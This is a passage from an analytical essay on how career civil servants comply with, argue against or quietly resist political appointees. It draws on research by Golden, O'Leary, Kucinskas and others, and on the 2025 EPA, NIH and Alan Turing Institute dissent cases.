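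Appointees also kept staff away from sensitive work. A favourable evaluation of a food programme for pregnant women and small children threatened their case for cutting the programme, so they rewrote the evaluation's introduction and added false statistics to its summary. Several psychologists who had been responsible for the study resigned, but no career official told Congress or the press. David Rush, the university epidemiologist who had directed the study, became suspicious when agency staff stopped returning his calls. He published the original results himself, and congressional auditors later confirmed that the agency had altered the evidence.

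Outsiders blocked other changes too. The administration dropped a plan to count ketchup as a vegetable in school lunches after campaign groups and members of Congress ridiculed it. Reagan blamed bureaucrats for leaking the plan, but political appointees had leaked it. When a policy fails in an agency full of people who oppose it, it is easy to assume that they caused the failure.

Career staff at the EPA, even the lawyers, mostly kept quiet. Anne Gorsuch, who ran the agency from 1981 to 1983, supported deep cuts to its budget, and her aides kept "hit lists" of career staff to dismiss, demote or transfer. She reorganised the enforcement office three times in a year. The lawyers there did not argue with her appointees, although they had much the same training as those at the Civil Rights Division. Many left, and they mostly blamed the way appointees had treated them rather than the policy.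 Only one of the 21 senior EPA staff whom Golden interviewed had argued openly with appointees, and he then received a series of lesser posts. The head of the noise pollution office was more typical. He thought the consequences of closing his office were tragic, but he closed it as ordered and made sure that his staff got other jobs in the agency.

Being in a profession that trains people to argue therefore seems to matter much less when arguing is dangerous. Golden concluded that the way appointees managed an agency was the strongest influence on its staff.

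Hugh Kaufman, a mid-level employee, did more than any other official to upset Reagan's plans for the EPA. He thought the agency was misusing money meant for cleaning up toxic waste. When his superiors' response did not satisfy him, he gave internal documents to a journalist and testified in Congress. The investigations that followed led to the resignations of Gorsuch and of Rita Lavelle, who ran the clean-up programme. Kaufman's senior colleagues thought he had damaged the agency's reputation, and some blamed him for this as much as they blamed Gorsuch.

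### Whether staff complied from duty or from fear

Golden concludes that senior career staff complied considerably more than they resisted. When they resisted, they mostly did so by arguing before a decision or by leaving. Very few tried to undermine a decision once an appointee had made it.

This rests heavily on what people chose to tell Golden, up to ten years after the events. Anyone who had sabotaged a policy would have had good reason to hide it from an interviewer, and might well have hidden it from colleagues too. Golden took sensible precautions by promising anonymity, asking people about their colleagues as well as themselves, and checking their accounts against those of former staff and outside observers. Some interviewees were strikingly frank, and one admitted that he had lied to Congress under oath to protect his political boss. But he was confessing to too much loyalty, and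 people may have been less frank about disloyalty, which most of them considered improper.

Golden's choice to interview senior staff is probably a bigger problem. EPA officials told Golden that the agency tended not to promote ardent environmentalists, so interviews with its senior managers would miss many of the people most likely to resist. White, in a working paper on bureaucratic resistance, quotes the president of a union representing EPA employees, who spoke of staff leaking to the press in the Reagan years because they feared for the agency's survival. The remark was partly a guess and is thin evidence, but Golden's interviewees also said that leaks occurred, though they mostly attributed the leaks to other people.

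Reagan, the president she chose to study, gave staff strong motives to resist, which makes their compliance more impressive. But his appointees also left them few opportunities, by rewriting their reports and keeping them out of meetings. The same people might have resisted more under leaders who wanted equally large changes but supervised them less closely, though four agencies under one president are too few to tell.

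Duty is also hard to tell from fear, because loyalty and passive compliance, as Golden defines them, can look exactly alike. She had to rely on what people said about their motives, and duty is more flattering to report than fear. Ambition also played some part. When two civil rights lawyers disagreed about how to handle a police hiring case, the one whose view suited Reynolds later became head of the section, while the other missed several promotions and left.

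The best evidence on how duty and fear affected staff comes from the EPA after Gorsuch resigned in 1983. Her successor, William Ruckelshaus, let staff back into meetings and promoted someone from the hit lists. Senior staff began to argue again, which suggests that fear had kept them quiet. But they did not start to obstruct his decisions, although this was now much safer. They accepted his plan to weigh the health risks of pollutants against the cost of reducing them, even though it was a marked change of policy and some had reservations. Lawyers in the Civil Rights Division likewise had little fear of reprisals and argued a great deal, but did not sabotage cases.

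Fear thus seems to have had more influence on whether staff objected before a decision, and duty on whether they carried it out afterwards. But the evidence for duty is not conclusive. Ruckelshaus also revived the enforcement of pollution laws, as most staff wanted, so they had less to resist than under Gorsuch. And the civil rights lawyers saw the administration as their client, which their professional ethics required them to serve. Engineers and scientists have no such client, and may feel more obliged to follow the evidence than the minister.

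## What is quiet resistance, and how common is it?

The senior EPA officials Golden studied mostly kept quiet under Reagan, but scientists in the agency's Seattle office secretly worked against his appointees. According to Rosemary O'Leary, who has studied such cases throughout her career, the scientists agreed on a common strategy and did not carry out orders they disagreed with.

O'Leary encountered her first case at 28, when she ran policy and planning for a state environmental agency. One of her most creative employees was leaking data to environmental groups and the press. He also denounced the governor's water policies at evening public hearings. Her boss shouted at her to fire him.

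### O'Leary's theory of guerrilla government

O'Leary's concept of guerrilla government is slightly broader than quiet resistance. It also covers acting against wishes that superiors have only implied, and some acts that are not secret. Most guerrillas stay hidden for tactical reasons, but a few eventually reveal themselves, as Edward Snowden did after leaking US surveillance documents in 2013. O'Leary also counts Claude Ferguson, a Forest Service ranger, although he used a form of voice when he joined a public lawsuit against his own agency for allowing off-road vehicles in an Indiana forest.

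The motives O'Leary found vary widely. Chiune Sugihara, a Japanese diplomat in Lithuania during the Second World War, secretly signed an estimated 10,000 visas to save Jewish refugees. At the other extreme, an official may delay a permit out of spite, or because somebody else got the promotion he wanted. Some guerrillas are committed to a particular method or technique, which technical staff may find familiar. Guerrillas can be on the left or the right, and O'Leary warns that they sometimes overlook the wider context and promote policies that don't fit with anything else the government is doing.

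O'Leary's list of guerrilla tactics includes obeying in public and disobeying in private, stalling, letting a superior's mistake go uncorrected, ghost-writing testimony for interest groups, and secretly courting legislators. It also includes building partnerships with other agencies and keeping on good terms with journalists, which many officials do with their superiors' approval. These last two are guerrilla tactics only when the superiors would object, so an observer who sees only the act can't tell whether it is resistance.

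O'Leary has identified four conditions that encourage guerrilla activity: staff have few chances to object internally, they think objecting openly would hurt them more than acting in secret, the issue touches values they hold deeply, or they believe leaving would damage the policy they care about. In Hirschman's terms, guerrillas have often given up on voice and see exit as harmful. Snowden had studied the case of Thomas Drake, an intelligence official who took his concerns about surveillance to Congress and then to a newspaper. Prosecutors charged Drake under the Espionage Act, and although the case largely collapsed, he lost his job and his savings.

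### Four scientists and a wetland

One of O'Leary's best-known cases concerns the wetlands of western Nevada, where for decades farms had taken much of the river water that used to reach the marshes. Three scientists at the US Department of the Interior and one at the Nevada Department of Wildlife wanted the law to reserve water for the wetlands, but their superiors did not. The four decided they had to "embarrass the government" and secretly campaigned for a bill in Congress.

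Their superiors testified against the bill, but Congress passed it in 1990. The law allowed the government to buy water rights for the wetlands. Nevada's voters backed the effort in a referendum.

The four scientists got what they wanted, but taxpayers had to pay for the water, and senior officials had to argue in public against a campaign that their own staff were helping to run. The scientists also took a risk, since an agency can discipline employees for much less. Such a clear success is probably not typical of quiet resistance. A secret campaign is likely to come to light if it ends in an act of Congress, but it may leave nothing for a researcher to find if it fails.

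O'Leary analyses cases like this through three bodies of research, which she calls lenses. One of these, research on bureaucratic politics, starts from the fact that career officials make policy whenever they use their discretion. They know the subject, usually outlast their political superiors, and control how a decision is carried out. In Nevada, legislators who wanted to know how much water a marsh needed had good reason to ask the people who worked there.

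From an organisation and management perspective, an agency is an open system that constantly exchanges information with the groups around it. Wildlife scientists routinely work with campaigners, universities and other agencies, so they already have the contacts they would need for a secret campaign. Their managers can't cut those contacts without damaging the scientists' normal work.

For the ethical lens, O'Leary draws on Dwight Waldo, a public administration scholar who listed a dozen obligations that officials may feel, including duties to the constitution, the law, their profession, their agency and the public. Waldo declined to rank them, so two conscientious colleagues can put different duties first and respond to the same order in opposite ways. The guerrillas O'Leary studied did not put their agency first and saw pressure from it as an obstacle to doing the right thing.

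O'Leary advises managers to let people argue. Of the 216 current and former public managers she surveyed, 213 said dissent is essential to a healthy organisation if managers handle it well. Cox (2025), in *Leading with dissent*, similarly concludes that leaders who listen to dissent may reduce the risk of guerrilla government.

In February 2017, O'Leary applied this reasoning to the new Trump administration, which had begun to restrict what federal scientists could say in public. She predicted more guerrilla government, saying of the president, "The more he clamps down on them, the worse it's going to get" (Diepenbrock, 2017, *How public organizations can manage dissent to avoid possible leaks, 'guerrilla government'*).

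### Caution under the first Trump administration

Jaime Kucinskas, a sociologist at Hamilton College, was already looking for people who might resist. She told Grossmann in *How Bureaucrats Deal with Political Chaos Above* that her research teams handed out questionnaires at the 2017 science and climate marches in Washington. They collected 391, but only 12 came from federal employees willing to be interviewed, and only seven of those did the interview. Kucinskas and her colleague Yvonne Zylan found their other interviewees mainly through professional contacts, universities and introductions from people they had already met.

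Kucinskas interviewed 66 people who worked for the government during Trump's first term and 11 who had worked in contested agencies under earlier presidents. Hamilton College (2024) puts the total at 127 interviews, spread over the beginning, middle and end of the term. All her interviewees described themselves as somewhere between centrist and Democratic. She presented the study as neutrally as she could, but Republicans weren't interested in taking part, according to The Scarlet & Black, a student newspaper.

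Kucinskas told Grossmann that only about five people in the sample had resisted overtly, even though it was made up of centrists and Democrats, some recruited at protests, and so should contain more resistance than the civil service as a whole. One of them was a lawyer who told an appointee that what he wanted was illegal. She also refused to sign a document after somebody edited it to say the opposite of what she meant. She felt able to do this because a more senior Republican appointee was protecting her.

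Covert obstruction seems to have been rare too. Kucinskas writes that a few people admitted to slow-walking (deliberately delaying) work they considered harmful. But they generally did their best to support decisions once appointees had made them, much as Golden's officials had under Reagan.

In what Kucinskas told Grossmann, the closest case to quiet resistance was that of an official who had no appointee directly above him for a while. He kept doing his job as he saw fit, although he suspected the administration would have wanted something else. He cut back when an appointee filled the post.

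Other people avoided the words "climate change" and described their projects as "environmental mitigation" or "community remediation". Some thought of this as resistance, but others said they changed their vocabulary for every new administration.

Many of Kucinskas's interviewees censored themselves. In *Accounting for Institutional Limitations on Agency under Trump* (Blog of the APA, 2025), she describes a manager in international affairs whose appointee kept a "bad list" of career staff. The manager stopped arguing with him about human rights because she had never seen anyone change his mind, and those who tried ended up on the list. A senior EPA official questioned requests she thought improper. Her superiors accused her of raising frivolous ethics questions and gave some of her powers to someone else.

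Another official, whom Kucinskas calls Yasin Abadi, received contradictory instructions from appointees who disagreed. He wanted to help them, but he had seen colleagues suffer for their mistakes. He decided to do only what was necessary "because it's safer", and by the end of the term he was wary of taking on anything new. An appointee who already distrusted career staff could easily have mistaken his caution for sabotage.

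According to Leiden University (2025), about 20% of Kucinskas's interviewees supported the new leadership or were indifferent to it, 25% resigned, and about half lived what she calls "split lives", keeping their objections out of the office. Outside work they protested, volunteered, wrote books or blogs, or drank too much wine. Kucinskas and Zylan report in *Civil servant exodus* that around 80% felt a conflict between their own values, their professional standards and what their leaders expected. Most of those who felt this conflict evidently neither left nor obstructed anything.

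Some of them wanted to leave but felt they couldn't. They told Kucinskas that they had student loans, were close to retirement, or had families who depended on the job's security and regular hours, as she explains in the Blog of the APA.

About one in four people in Kucinskas's sample left, which is close to normal turnover. Bolton and colleagues found that an average of about 6% of all federal employees and 8% of senior career executives leave each year. At those rates, between 22% and 28% would leave over any four-year presidential term. The comparison is rough because Kucinskas's sample isn't random and she didn't follow everyone for the full four years. Her interviews are good evidence that some people left because they could no longer influence their agency's work, but they don't show that more people left than usual.

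It is hard to say how far her sample understates resistance. People with the most to hide had good reason to avoid a recorded interview with a professor, and the poor response at the marches suggests that many were nervous. Edward Page, reviewing Kucinskas's book *The Loyalty Trap* (2025), notes that most of her interviewees belonged to the Senior Executive Service. Golden's interviewees were mostly senior too, and some evidence suggests that senior people are less inclined to sabotage.

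### What Brazilian officials said they would do

That evidence comes from Brazil. *Exit, Voice, and Sabotage* (Schuster, Mikkelsen and colleagues, 2021) examines how officials respond to what it calls unprincipled principals, meaning politicians with little commitment to the public interest. It uses a survey of federal employees conducted between July and September 2017, during the presidency of Michel Temer. Temer had taken office after Congress impeached his predecessor, a recording had recently appeared to show him endorsing bribes, and his approval rating had fallen to 3% in some polls.

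The survey went to 26,616 employees of 14 federal institutions. About 4,000 responded, and 1,695 answered all the questions on motivation and sabotage. Respondents were asked to imagine that management insisted on a policy they were convinced was against the public interest and could do society significant harm, and to say how often they would expect to react in each of several ways. Everyone considered the same hypothetical case, so the study was not an experiment.

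| Reaction | Would do it at least "often" |
|---|---|
| Try to convince management to stop the policy | 64.3% |
| Privately try to convince colleagues not to implement it | 38.3% |
| Quit if they had to implement it | 33.7% |
| Privately try to tell outside groups or the media about the harm | 30.4% |
| Privately try to disobey | 25.1% |
| Privately try to undermine the policy inside the agency | 24.4% |

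About 12% would often take all four private actions, which Schuster and colleagues count as sabotage. Only 7.5% would rarely or never do anything on the list.

The researchers mainly studied public service motivation, which is roughly the desire to serve the public even at some sacrifice to oneself. They measured it by asking how far people agreed with 16 statements, such as "I am willing to risk personal loss to help society". They scored voice, exit and sabotage each from 0 (never) to 4 (always or almost always). People who were one point higher in public service motivation scored about 0.7 points higher on voice, 0.5 on exit and 0.2 on sabotage. The link with sabotage is weak, since 0.2 points is only a fifth of the step from "rarely" to "sometimes".

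Managers were less willing than other staff to sabotage a policy and more willing to argue or quit. People whose superiors watched them closely, or who thought the government could easily dismiss them, were also less willing to sabotage a policy, but neither factor clearly affected their willingness to argue.

Those who said they would often quit were almost four times as willing as the others to commit sabotage. Schuster and colleagues infer that resistance to a bad government may fade over time, because the people most inclined to resist are also the most inclined to leave. This inference is plausible, but it assumes that people who say they would quit actually do. The loans and pensions that kept Kucinskas's interviewees in their jobs suggest that many would not.

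The survey's percentages are a poor guide to how many officials actually sabotage policies. Only 15% of those invited responded, and the respondents were better educated than their colleagues. It is also much easier to imagine a brave act than to carry it out. People who like to see themselves as public-spirited may exaggerate both their motivation and their willingness to resist, which would make the two correlate even if neither affected the other. Schuster and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out.

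The hypothetical policy was also extreme. An expert whose minister moves her from one research topic to another will seldom be convinced that the change could seriously harm society, so she should be less willing to sabotage it than the Brazilian figures suggest.

### Worse work without sabotage

Spenkuch and colleagues examined how well officials did their jobs to find out whether political disagreement affects their work. Most government work is hard to compare, so they chose procurement officers, who buy goods and services for the government and supervise the contracts. They linked more than a million contracts to over 15,000 officers, again using voter registrations to identify each officer's party.

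The researchers then compared the same officers under different presidents. A Republican officer shared the president's party under George W. Bush, no longer did under Barack Obama, and did again under Donald Trump. If her contracts went further over budget under Obama while Democratic officers' overruns shrank, the officers' politics probably contributed to the change.

The average contract cost 18.6% more than its initial price. When the officer and the president belonged to different parties, the overrun was larger by about 1% of the initial price. That is roughly 6% of the usual overrun, though a 2021 working paper by Spenkuch and colleagues put it at 8%. For contracts above $25,000, the difference was 1.8% of the initial price. Contracts with a long planned duration also ran later when the parties differed. The effects were about the same for Democrats and Republicans.

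The pattern doesn't fit sabotage well, though sabotage could explain it. An officer who wanted to obstruct a president's programme would gain little by letting an ordinary maintenance contract go over budget. Sabotage of hated policies should also produce the largest effect in the most politically contested departments, but no single department accounts for the effect.

Spenkuch and colleagues think the most likely cause is low morale. They found no sign that officers got harder contracts or heavier workloads under the other party's president, or that good work helped their chances of promotion less. They also analyzed 5.6 million responses to the government's annual staff survey. The survey is anonymous and doesn't ask about party, so the researchers estimated each person's chance of being a Democrat from their sex, ethnic minority status and department. Under Democratic presidents, respondents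 more likely to be Democrats reported making more effort and identifying more closely with their agency's mission. The estimate of party is crude, and the researchers call this evidence suggestive.

An officer with low morale might check invoices a little less carefully or wait another day before chasing a late supplier, without deciding to work badly. Staff who were probably of the president's party reported more frequent and constructive feedback from their supervisors, so part of the effect could also come from managers who pay less attention to people they don't trust. In that case, a politician who treats career staff as enemies might get worse work from them and then take it as proof that he was right about them.

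Some officers may still have slacked on purpose. An average effect of 1% could mean that nearly everyone did slightly worse or that a few people did a lot of damage. The results held up when the researchers changed their rule for excluding extreme overruns, so a few saboteurs are a less likely explanation. But procurement is routine work that both parties need, so officers' performance in it is weak evidence of how a climate scientist would act when her minister closes her programme.

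### Why nobody knows the true rate

O'Leary spent a year reading about how researchers had investigated other things that people hide, such as crack dealing, employee theft and cigarette black markets in prisons. She combined several of their methods, including interviews, questionnaires and direct observation. This approach works well for finding out how guerrillas operate, but it can't show how common they are, because she looked for cases rather than drawing a random sample of officials.

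Even if researchers could observe everyone, their estimate of how common quiet resistance is would depend on how they defined it. Some of Kucinskas's interviewees regarded keeping notes on appointees' misconduct as resistance, and she lists office gossip as a very weak form of it. A definition that includes these acts would make resistance look common, while one limited to deliberate obstruction of policy would make it look rare. Leaks are also hard to classify. Kucinskas told Grossmann that appointees sometimes complained of a "leak" when campaigners had read a government website, and that some real leaks seemed to come from appointees themselves.

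Politicians and their allies have reasons to exaggerate resistance, because it gives them someone to blame when a policy fails and supports the case for making career staff easier to fire. Spenkuch and colleagues recall that in 2020 a spokesman for the US health department accused the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention of harbouring a "resistance unit" and of "sedition". At the time, the agency's scientists were openly disagreeing with the administration about what to tell the public about COVID-19.

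People who admire resistance exaggerate it too. In 2018 an anonymous official wrote in the *New York Times* that many of his colleagues had vowed to thwart the president's "more misguided impulses". Schuster and colleagues point out that the author, Miles Taylor, was a political appointee, though readers could easily have taken his article as evidence about the civil service. Officials who went along with policies they hated may also prefer to remember resisting a little.

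From the evidence, I think deliberate obstruction is uncommon among senior US career staff, and small evasions, such as renaming a project, are much more common. Junior specialists may obstruct more than their managers, but the only support for this is what Brazilian officials said about a hypothetical policy.

Survey researchers can ask about secret behaviour without making anyone confess. They show half the staff a list of four harmless statements and ask only how many are true of them. The other half see the same list plus a fifth statement, such as "I have deliberately delayed work on a policy I opposed". If the first group's average is 2.0 and the second group's is 2.1, about 10% of staff have probably done it, and nobody knows which ones. The method needs many respondents. In an agency with 200 staff, a difference of 0.1 could easily arise by chance, so the method would work for a whole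 civil service but not for a small technical institute.

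## What happens to government scientists who protest openly?

People who sign open letters are easier to count than covert resisters because they give their names. In June 2025, staff at two US agencies wrote open letters to their leaders. Scientists at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, wrote to their director on 9 June, and employees of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote to their administrator on 30 June. The NIH director invited some of his critics to a meeting. The EPA put most of its named critics on leave within days and later dismissed some of them. That summer, staff at the Alan Turing Institute, a British research charity, protested less publicly by complaining to a regulator.

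### The EPA's Declaration of Dissent

Lee Zeldin, President Trump's EPA administrator, was cutting environmental regulation and reorganising the agency. In their *Declaration of Dissent* (2025), EPA employees objected to partisan messages in official press releases, to decisions that contradicted the agency's own findings on asbestos, mercury and greenhouse gases, and to the end of programmes for the communities most exposed to pollution. They also opposed a plan to move the agency's researchers into the offices that write regulations, where they thought politicians could interfere more easily, and accused Zeldin of promoting a culture of fear.

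They were less specific about what they wanted him to do, asking him to consider their concerns and "correct course". They sent copies to Congress but did not threaten to refuse any work. They said they had written the letter in a personal capacity, in their own time and without the agency's resources.

Volcovici reported that 278 people had signed the letter when it was released, 174 of them with their full names. The others stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation.

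Officials began matching names to employees within hours. Bogardus (2025), in *Inside EPA's hunt for employees who signed the dissent letter*, reconstructs the search from internal emails. A senior official colour-coded 215 names and found 160 current employees among them. Stand Up for Science, a campaign group that helped organise the letter, took the names off its website, but officials recovered them from an internet archive. On 3 July the agency put 145 people on leave. It then searched their work computers and email accounts, and made them say in a survey whether they had used government equipment to view or sign the letter.

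Eighteen of the 160 had already accepted the government's offer of paid leave followed by resignation, so they had less to lose than their colleagues. The signatories wrote that few people had taken such offers freely, and that most were worried about money or expected to lose their jobs anyway.

Zeldin announced that he had zero tolerance for bureaucrats "unlawfully undermining, sabotaging, and undercutting" the agenda voters had chosen. Staff had emailed him a letter with their names attached, which is a strange thing to call sabotage. Anyone who read only his statement might think the agency had caught people secretly obstructing its work.

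According to *Zeldin disciplined EPA dissenters after ethics office found no ‘concern’* (Bogardus, 2026), the head of the EPA's ethics office wrote on 1 July that the letter's signatories were simply exercising their right to free speech. The next day Nate Nichols, an agency employment lawyer, advised against any action that staff might see as retaliation, because the constitution probably protected the letter. Several political appointees received his advice that evening, before the agency put anyone on leave.

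Bogardus (2026) reports in *Trump EPA punished dissenters despite 'legal risk' warning* that the EPA later described this as preliminary, staff-level advice about the risk of being sued. Zeldin told a House committee in April 2026 that he had acted on the advice of counsel. House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2026) found that claim hard to reconcile with Nichols's email and demanded to see the advice. He may have had other advice that the agency has not released.

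The same Democrats quote a letter in which an EPA official told Congress that the zero-tolerance policy covers what employees do "during their official work duty". That wording would not cover a letter signed at home. A group of senators wrote in June 2026 that the agency had produced no evidence that signatories used its resources.

### Who lost their jobs at the EPA

Counts of the punishments differ. In spring 2026 the agency's largest union estimated that the EPA had removed nine employees, terminated six who were still on probation, and suspended more than 50 for two weeks without pay. Others received a reprimand or no penalty. The union's figure for probationary staff seems slightly low, since seven of them later sued. Counting seven instead of six gives at least 16 dismissals, or about one in nine of the people put on leave. In a letter from the Office of Senator Van Hollen (2026),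 the senators reported 20 dismissals and more than 140 suspensions, but the second figure doesn't fit with reports that some people received only a reprimand.

Although all the signatories had endorsed the same text, the agency dismissed some and reprimanded others, explaining that those it dismissed had public-facing jobs. EPA's *Redacted Termination Notice* (2025) concerns an employee who sometimes dealt with the public. The official who decided the case wrote that such a position required "alignment with the Agency’s communication strategies". The official gave weight to the employee's "Distinguished" performance rating, awards and clean record, but considered the misconduct too serious for a lesser penalty and objected that the employee had taken no responsibility for it. The official also complained that the employee had not supported the declaration's claims with enough evidence. The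 published declaration contains dozens of links, mostly to agency announcements and news reports.

The agency's argument about public-facing jobs has some merit. An employee who explains a policy to residents and, on her own time, signs a statement that the agency's actions endanger their health may lose the trust of both the residents and the agency. But the employee in this case said that signing had not affected any of her working relationships, and the official gave no example of one that it had harmed.

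Legal vulnerability may explain the pattern better. Probationary staff, whom an agency can dismiss much more easily than other employees, made up nearly half of those who lost their jobs. Union officials, who have extra protection when they speak for employees, mostly escaped punishment. Wagner (2026) reports in *Fired EPA dissenters sue for reinstatement, alleging First Amendment violations* that the seven who sued claim the agency chose them because they had fewer protections. To test this explanation, we would need to know how many probationary employees signed the letter and kept their jobs.

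Six of the longer-serving employees appealed in December 2025 to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal workers' appeals against dismissal. They had worked at the agency for between one and four decades and included a biologist, an epidemiologist and a lawyer. The board had not ruled by May 2026 and apparently has not done so since. The seven probationary employees sued in federal courts in Washington and Illinois around the letter's first anniversary, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Seven Former EPA Workers File Lawsuits Alleging Unjust Firings*.

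The union has had trouble defending the dismissed employees because the EPA cancelled its contract after Trump removed collective bargaining rights from much of the federal workforce. Without the contract, the union can't file grievances. *EPA workers fired over dissent letter appeal to MSPB* (Government Executive, 2025) also reports the union president's complaint that the administration had left the appeals board "essentially frozen". In September 2026, with the employees still fighting for their jobs more than a year after the letter, the union sued, alleging that the EPA had ended the contract partly to make it easier to discipline the signatories (Wagner, 2026, *EPA union sues management over contract termination*).

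Some conservatives see the lawsuits as an attempt to overrule an election. Lucas (2026), in *Deep State Strikes, as EPA Employees Who Signed Anti-Trump Letter Sue*, describes them as another case of bureaucrats challenging elected leaders and notes that the litigation group behind them has ties to a prominent Democratic lawyer. Zeldin was entitled to change the agency's policies, but the letter did not stop him from doing so, because the signatories had criticised the policies without refusing to carry them out.

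### The Bethesda Declaration

The NIH letter, the Bethesda Declaration, is named after the Washington suburb where the agency has its headquarters. The name also alludes to the Great Barrington Declaration, an open letter of October 2020 against COVID-19 lockdowns. NIH staff addressed their letter to Jay Bhattacharya, now the agency's director, who had co-signed the 2020 letter to challenge the scientific establishment. NIH officials were among those who called that letter's proposals dangerous.

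The NIH staff who signed the declaration objected to political interference in research, the interruption of work with foreign scientists, the weakening of peer review, a cap on payments for universities' research infrastructure, and cuts to essential staff. According to the Partnership to End Addiction's *Scientists challenge NIH policies in declaration*, 92 staff signed by name and 250 endorsed the letter anonymously, from all 27 of the agency's institutes and centres. Support later grew to more than 600 staff.

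Almost three-quarters of the first NIH signatories withheld their names, compared with 37% at the EPA, though the NIH scientists turned out to have less to fear. EPA staff published their letter three weeks after the NIH letter, by which time the NIH director had replied politely and punished nobody. That response may have made signing by name look safer to EPA staff than it was.

Bhattacharya replied that the letter contained "fundamental misconceptions" but that respectful dissent in science was productive, according to Texas Public Radio (2025). On 21 July he held a roundtable with signatories. In *The Bethesda Declaration*, an update published in June 2026, signatories Adams, Anjos Breeden and colleagues write that the meeting gave them some optimism, but that he then largely ignored what they had said. Demasi notes that Bhattacharya and the health department dispute many of the original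 letter's claims and say their reforms will raise scientific standards.

NIH put one organiser, Jenna Norton, on paid leave on 13 November 2025, her first day back after a government shutdown. It gave no reason. Norton told The Public's Radio she suspected it was because she had spoken out. She had also criticised the administration during the shutdown, so we can't tell how much the declaration contributed. She was back at work by early May 2026, according to 27 UNIHTED's *NIH Vigil 5/2/26, Anniversary Edition* (2026).

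### Why the NIH signatories fared better

An obvious explanation is that punishing the signatories would have broken a public promise Bhattacharya had made only a few months earlier. At his confirmation hearing he had called dissent "the very essence of science" (Ellgren, 2025). In April 2025 he promised NIH scientists that they could speak freely, in their official duties and in private, without risking retaliation at work. The signatories reminded him of this promise in their letter. At a Senate hearing soon after the letter appeared, Patty Murray, a Democratic senator, told him she expected that none of them would face retaliation.

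The EPA employees also quoted what Zeldin, their administrator, had told senators about environmental stewardship and asked him to honour it. He could say he was already looking after the environment as promised, and he had made no comparable promise to tolerate criticism from his staff.

Bhattacharya's views may matter less than they seem to, because most other agencies were lenient too. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), which is helping to represent dismissed EPA staff, compared five agencies whose employees had signed protest letters. The table follows PEER's *EPA Alone Pursues Discipline Against Federal Workers Who Signed Dissent Letter* (2026), with the EPA's reprimands added.

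| Agency | How it had treated signatories by May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Environmental Protection Agency | Dismissed some, suspended others without pay, reprimanded others |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency | Put more than a dozen on paid leave for eight months, then took them back |
| National Institutes of Health | Put one on paid leave for about six months, then took her back; took no action against most others |
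| National Aeronautics and Space Administration | Took no disciplinary action |
| National Science Foundation | Took no disciplinary action |

PEER has an interest in making the EPA look exceptional, but its account of the NIH and the emergency agency matches what NIH staff and their supporters reported at the time. All five agencies answered to the same president, so whether to punish people was apparently mostly up to each agency's leaders. Golden reached a similar conclusion about Reagan's appointees.

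The letters themselves may also have played a part. The EPA employees addressed Zeldin as "you", accused him of recklessness and suggested that his office might have broken the law against partisan activity by officials. An administrator might take this more personally than complaints about a policy. But the NIH signatories were also harsh, writing that their leaders put "political momentum over human safety".

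Bhattacharya lost very little by tolerating the NIH letter. His roundtable resembles what Thomson called the domestication of dissenters. Adams and colleagues report that NIH funded 24% less new research in the 2025 financial year than the year before. The agency's calls for research proposals fell from more than 700 a year to 17 in the first half of the 2026 financial year, because political appointees must now approve them. The agency also plans to hide peer reviewers' numerical scores from the staff who recommend which projects to fund.

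NIH now cancels existing grants far less often than in early 2025, which is the closest thing to a concession. The signatories counted 5,522 cancelled grants. They don't claim credit for the change, and they point out that every new award has a clause that lets the agency cancel it if it no longer matches "agency priorities".

The number of people who could protest has fallen. NIH has lost more than 4,400 employees, about a fifth of its staff, since the start of 2025, according to Government Executive (2026). They include 1,112 workers with PhDs who had left by January 2026, according to an analysis by the journal *Science* cited in *Ginexi Written Testimony* (Ginexi, 2026). Neither figure shows how many left in protest.

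### The Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute, founded in 2015, is Britain's national institute for data science and AI. It is separate from the UK institute that Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, had renamed. The Turing is a charity with its own trustees, so a minister can't run it the way he runs a department, but it depends heavily on public money. In 2024 the government announced £100 million for it, on top of existing grants.

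In 2024, before Kyle intervened, more than 90 staff at the Turing complained to the board about a cost-cutting programme that included redundancies, according to Charity Times' *Charity Commission considers complaint from Alan Turing Institute whistleblowers*. UK Research and Innovation, the public body that funds the institute, also received a complaint, and an independent investigation of it found no concerns.

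In July 2025 Kyle wrote to the institute's chair, Douglas Gurr, telling the institute to reform itself further and to "prioritise its defence, national security and sovereign capabilities" (quoted in Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute*, 2025). Staff understood the letter as a threat to the institute's funding, and within weeks a group of them complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. Unlike the American scientists, they did not publish their names.

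Most of the staff complaints that have become public concern management rather than military work. In *Alan Turing Institute Staff Complain of Toxic Culture and Failures*, Greenberg reports that staff accused the institute's leaders of misusing public funds, allowing a toxic culture and failing to deliver its mission. Their complaint had eight points, and they warned that the institute might collapse because of Kyle's threat to its funding. That warning doesn't show that they objected to what the minister wanted the institute to do. The 2024 complaint can't have been a response to Kyle's letter, because staff sent it months earlier.

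The grievances may overlap. Management's restructuring plan, Turing 2.0, was already meant to turn the institute's research towards national security before Kyle wrote, so staff who objected to redundancies may also have objected to the new direction. A single unnamed source also complained to BusinessCloud that money was going to consultancy-style contracts and "politically driven projects" instead of science. This is the clearest objection to the institute's direction in the public accounts.

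The choice of regulator also affects what people complain about. The Charity Commission can ask whether trustees are running a charity properly, but it can't tell a minister what research to pay for, so even a scientist who mainly disliked defence work would have had good reason to complain to it about governance. The staff's complaint is therefore reasonable evidence that they were unhappy with their managers, but weak evidence that they accepted the new mission.

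The institute's chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her resignation at the start of September 2025. The Charity Commission had already opened a compliance case. Staff might reasonably have claimed a victory, but Kyle had also been pressing for reform, and Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025) emphasises his part in its headline. Outsiders cannot tell whether pressure from staff or from Kyle mattered more.

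The commission later gave the trustees formal advice about their duties. Briefly's *Charity Commission warns Alan Turing Institute of its legal duties after complaints* cites Jennifer Sigafoos, who took this as a sign that the commission was not fully satisfied with how the trustees had acted.

The redirection went ahead. The institute said it would step up its work on defence and national security, and also on environment and health. Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* notes that the institute had worked in all four areas from the start. The government therefore changed the balance of the institute's research but did not replace it all. Health and environmental research seem to have continued because the institute could present them as government priorities too, and there is no sign that the staff complaint protected them.

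### Whether protest changed anything

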